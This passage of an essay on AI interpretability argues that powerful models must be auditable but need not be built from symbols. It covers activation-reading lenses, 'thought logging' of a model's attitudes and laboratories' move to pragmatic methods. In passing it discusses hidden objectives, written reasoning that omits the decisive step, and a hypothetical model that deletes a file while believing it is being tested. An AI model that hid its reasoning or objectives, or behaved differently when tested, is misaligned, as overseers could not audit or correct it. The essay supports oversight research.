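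These results suggest that symbols are not enough for an audit. An auditor can correctly understand all of the written reasoning and still miss the step that determined the answer, because the model took that step in its activations. Symbols help an auditor only to the extent that the computation depends on them. A calculator's computation consists of operations on digits, but a model's written reasoning may be only part of its computation, and sometimes a part the model could have done without.

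Developers could try to enforce this by limiting how much a model can work out between one text token and the next, though the limit might well make the model less capable. Otherwise auditors need a way to read the steps that the model doesn't write down. One tool for this is Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, and the lens averages many of these tables, taken at different places in texts.

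Some of those places add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sort the activations into groups, calculate a separate table for each group, and combine the tables with weights that in practice mostly discard the bad groups. They report, as an early finding, that the improved lens more reliably shows the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. The lens still applies one fixed calculation to every activation vector in a layer, so it needs directions to keep roughly the same meaning across texts, but it doesn't need the activations to be digital.

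Reading activations may not stay possible either. UK AISI's May report lists interpretable internal representations among the properties that future systems might lack.

### Contents without tokens

The demand that explanations use symbols is easier to defend than the demand that models be built from them. An auditor has to tell other people what she has found, and they couldn't learn this from a list of numbers. Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough either, since "kill" and "humans" fit both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition is not enough, because a model that believes banks often deny loans to some group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

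Chalmers therefore wants interpretability to identify propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or supposition towards propositions. The long-term aim is a system for "thought logging", which would record a model's most relevant attitudes over time. An invented extract from such a log might look like this:

| Attitude | Content | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | This conversation is a test. | 0.9 |
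| Goal | Finish the task that the user set. | strong |
| Supposition | The user is a doctor. | – |

The log consists of sentences, so it meets the demand on explanations, but the model need not contain sentences. Chalmers allows for "generalized propositional attitudes", whose contents need not be structured like sentences. A mouse may have something like a map of the places it knows. The map can be accurate or inaccurate, and a scientist can describe it by the arrangement of places it represents or by the set of possible situations in which it would be correct. Beliefs can also come in degrees. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain has a credence of 0.25, and credences can vary as smoothly as the bend in a thermostat's strip.

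Chalmers connects this project with what philosophers call radical interpretation. In 1974 David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. In Donald Davidson's 1973 version, the interpreter can use only behaviour. An auditor with access to a model's activations is in something like Lewis's position, while one who can only talk to the model is in Davidson's. Neither version requires the interpreter to find a sentence written in the subject's head.

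Investigators sometimes need to know which of two attitudes led to an action. Lindsey writes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the context drove its decision. Suppose a model deleted a file while it believed both that it was in a test and that the user had given permission. To find out which belief mattered, an investigator could weaken each in turn, without changing the other, and run the model again. This is possible only if the model represents the two beliefs separately enough to alter one at a time. Complete separation would make the result cleaner, but the test doesn't need either belief to be simply present or absent, because halving a belief's strength would also be informative.

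### What laboratories now expect of their tools

The demand on methods has lost support in practice. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They choose a problem that matters for safety and find a task that measures progress on it. Then, as their summary recommends, they start with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model, reading its reasoning or training a probe, and design something more complicated only if these fail.

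They changed course partly because of their experience with SAEs, which they had spent much of 2024 studying. They had hoped that an SAE would turn any activation into a form that people could read, and had judged progress by how accurately it reproduced the activations with few latents. In hindsight, they could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant. Smith and colleagues had already written that they were unsure whether a model has a set of "true concepts", and that a decent approximation might be good enough to detect deception.

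Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including methods for monitoring activations and investigating incidents.

Critics think the field is giving up too early. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the most important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be good for. Another answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a more specific worry, that if research has to beat simple baselines, it will be selected for its scores rather than for the understanding it provides.

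The laboratories' decisions are evidence about which tools are useful now, but they don't show that a complete account of a network is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out success with more time and investment. The older ambition also still makes sense for certifying that a model has no hidden objective. An auditor can find a hidden objective with one good lead, but to certify that there is none, the auditor has to be sure of having looked everywhere. That would be possible with a finite list of symbols but not with the infinitely many directions in a layer, which is perhaps the best remaining reason to want symbols. Even so, checking each symbol would not be enough, because a dangerous plan could combine harmless symbols in a new way, and there would be far too many combinations to inspect.

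### Whether powerful systems must be auditable

The last premise is about what people ought to accept, so experiments alone can't settle it. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) holds that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a practical reason to agree. Developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and in several recent incidents, including one during the institute's own tests, the systems did not. People therefore need to be able to notice bad behaviour and find out afterwards what happened.

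The law can require transparency and explanations without mentioning symbols. Article 13 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. Neither article specifies what the parts of a system must be like. A bank might be able to explain the main reasons for refusing a loan without knowing what any neuron represents.

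Accepting that powerful systems must be auditable therefore doesn't commit anyone to building them from symbols. A rule requiring symbols could even do harm. Developers might satisfy it with definite tokens whose labels describe only what they hope the tokens represent, or with written reasoning that omits the decisive step, and some of the designs that come closest to meeting it need hundreds of times more computation. It would make more sense to require that auditors be able to find flaws. A regulator could have one team plant a flaw in a copy of a model and a second team look for it with the access real auditors would have. If a model couldn't pass with probes and readable reasoning, its developer would have a reason to try more discrete units, and would have to show that they helped.
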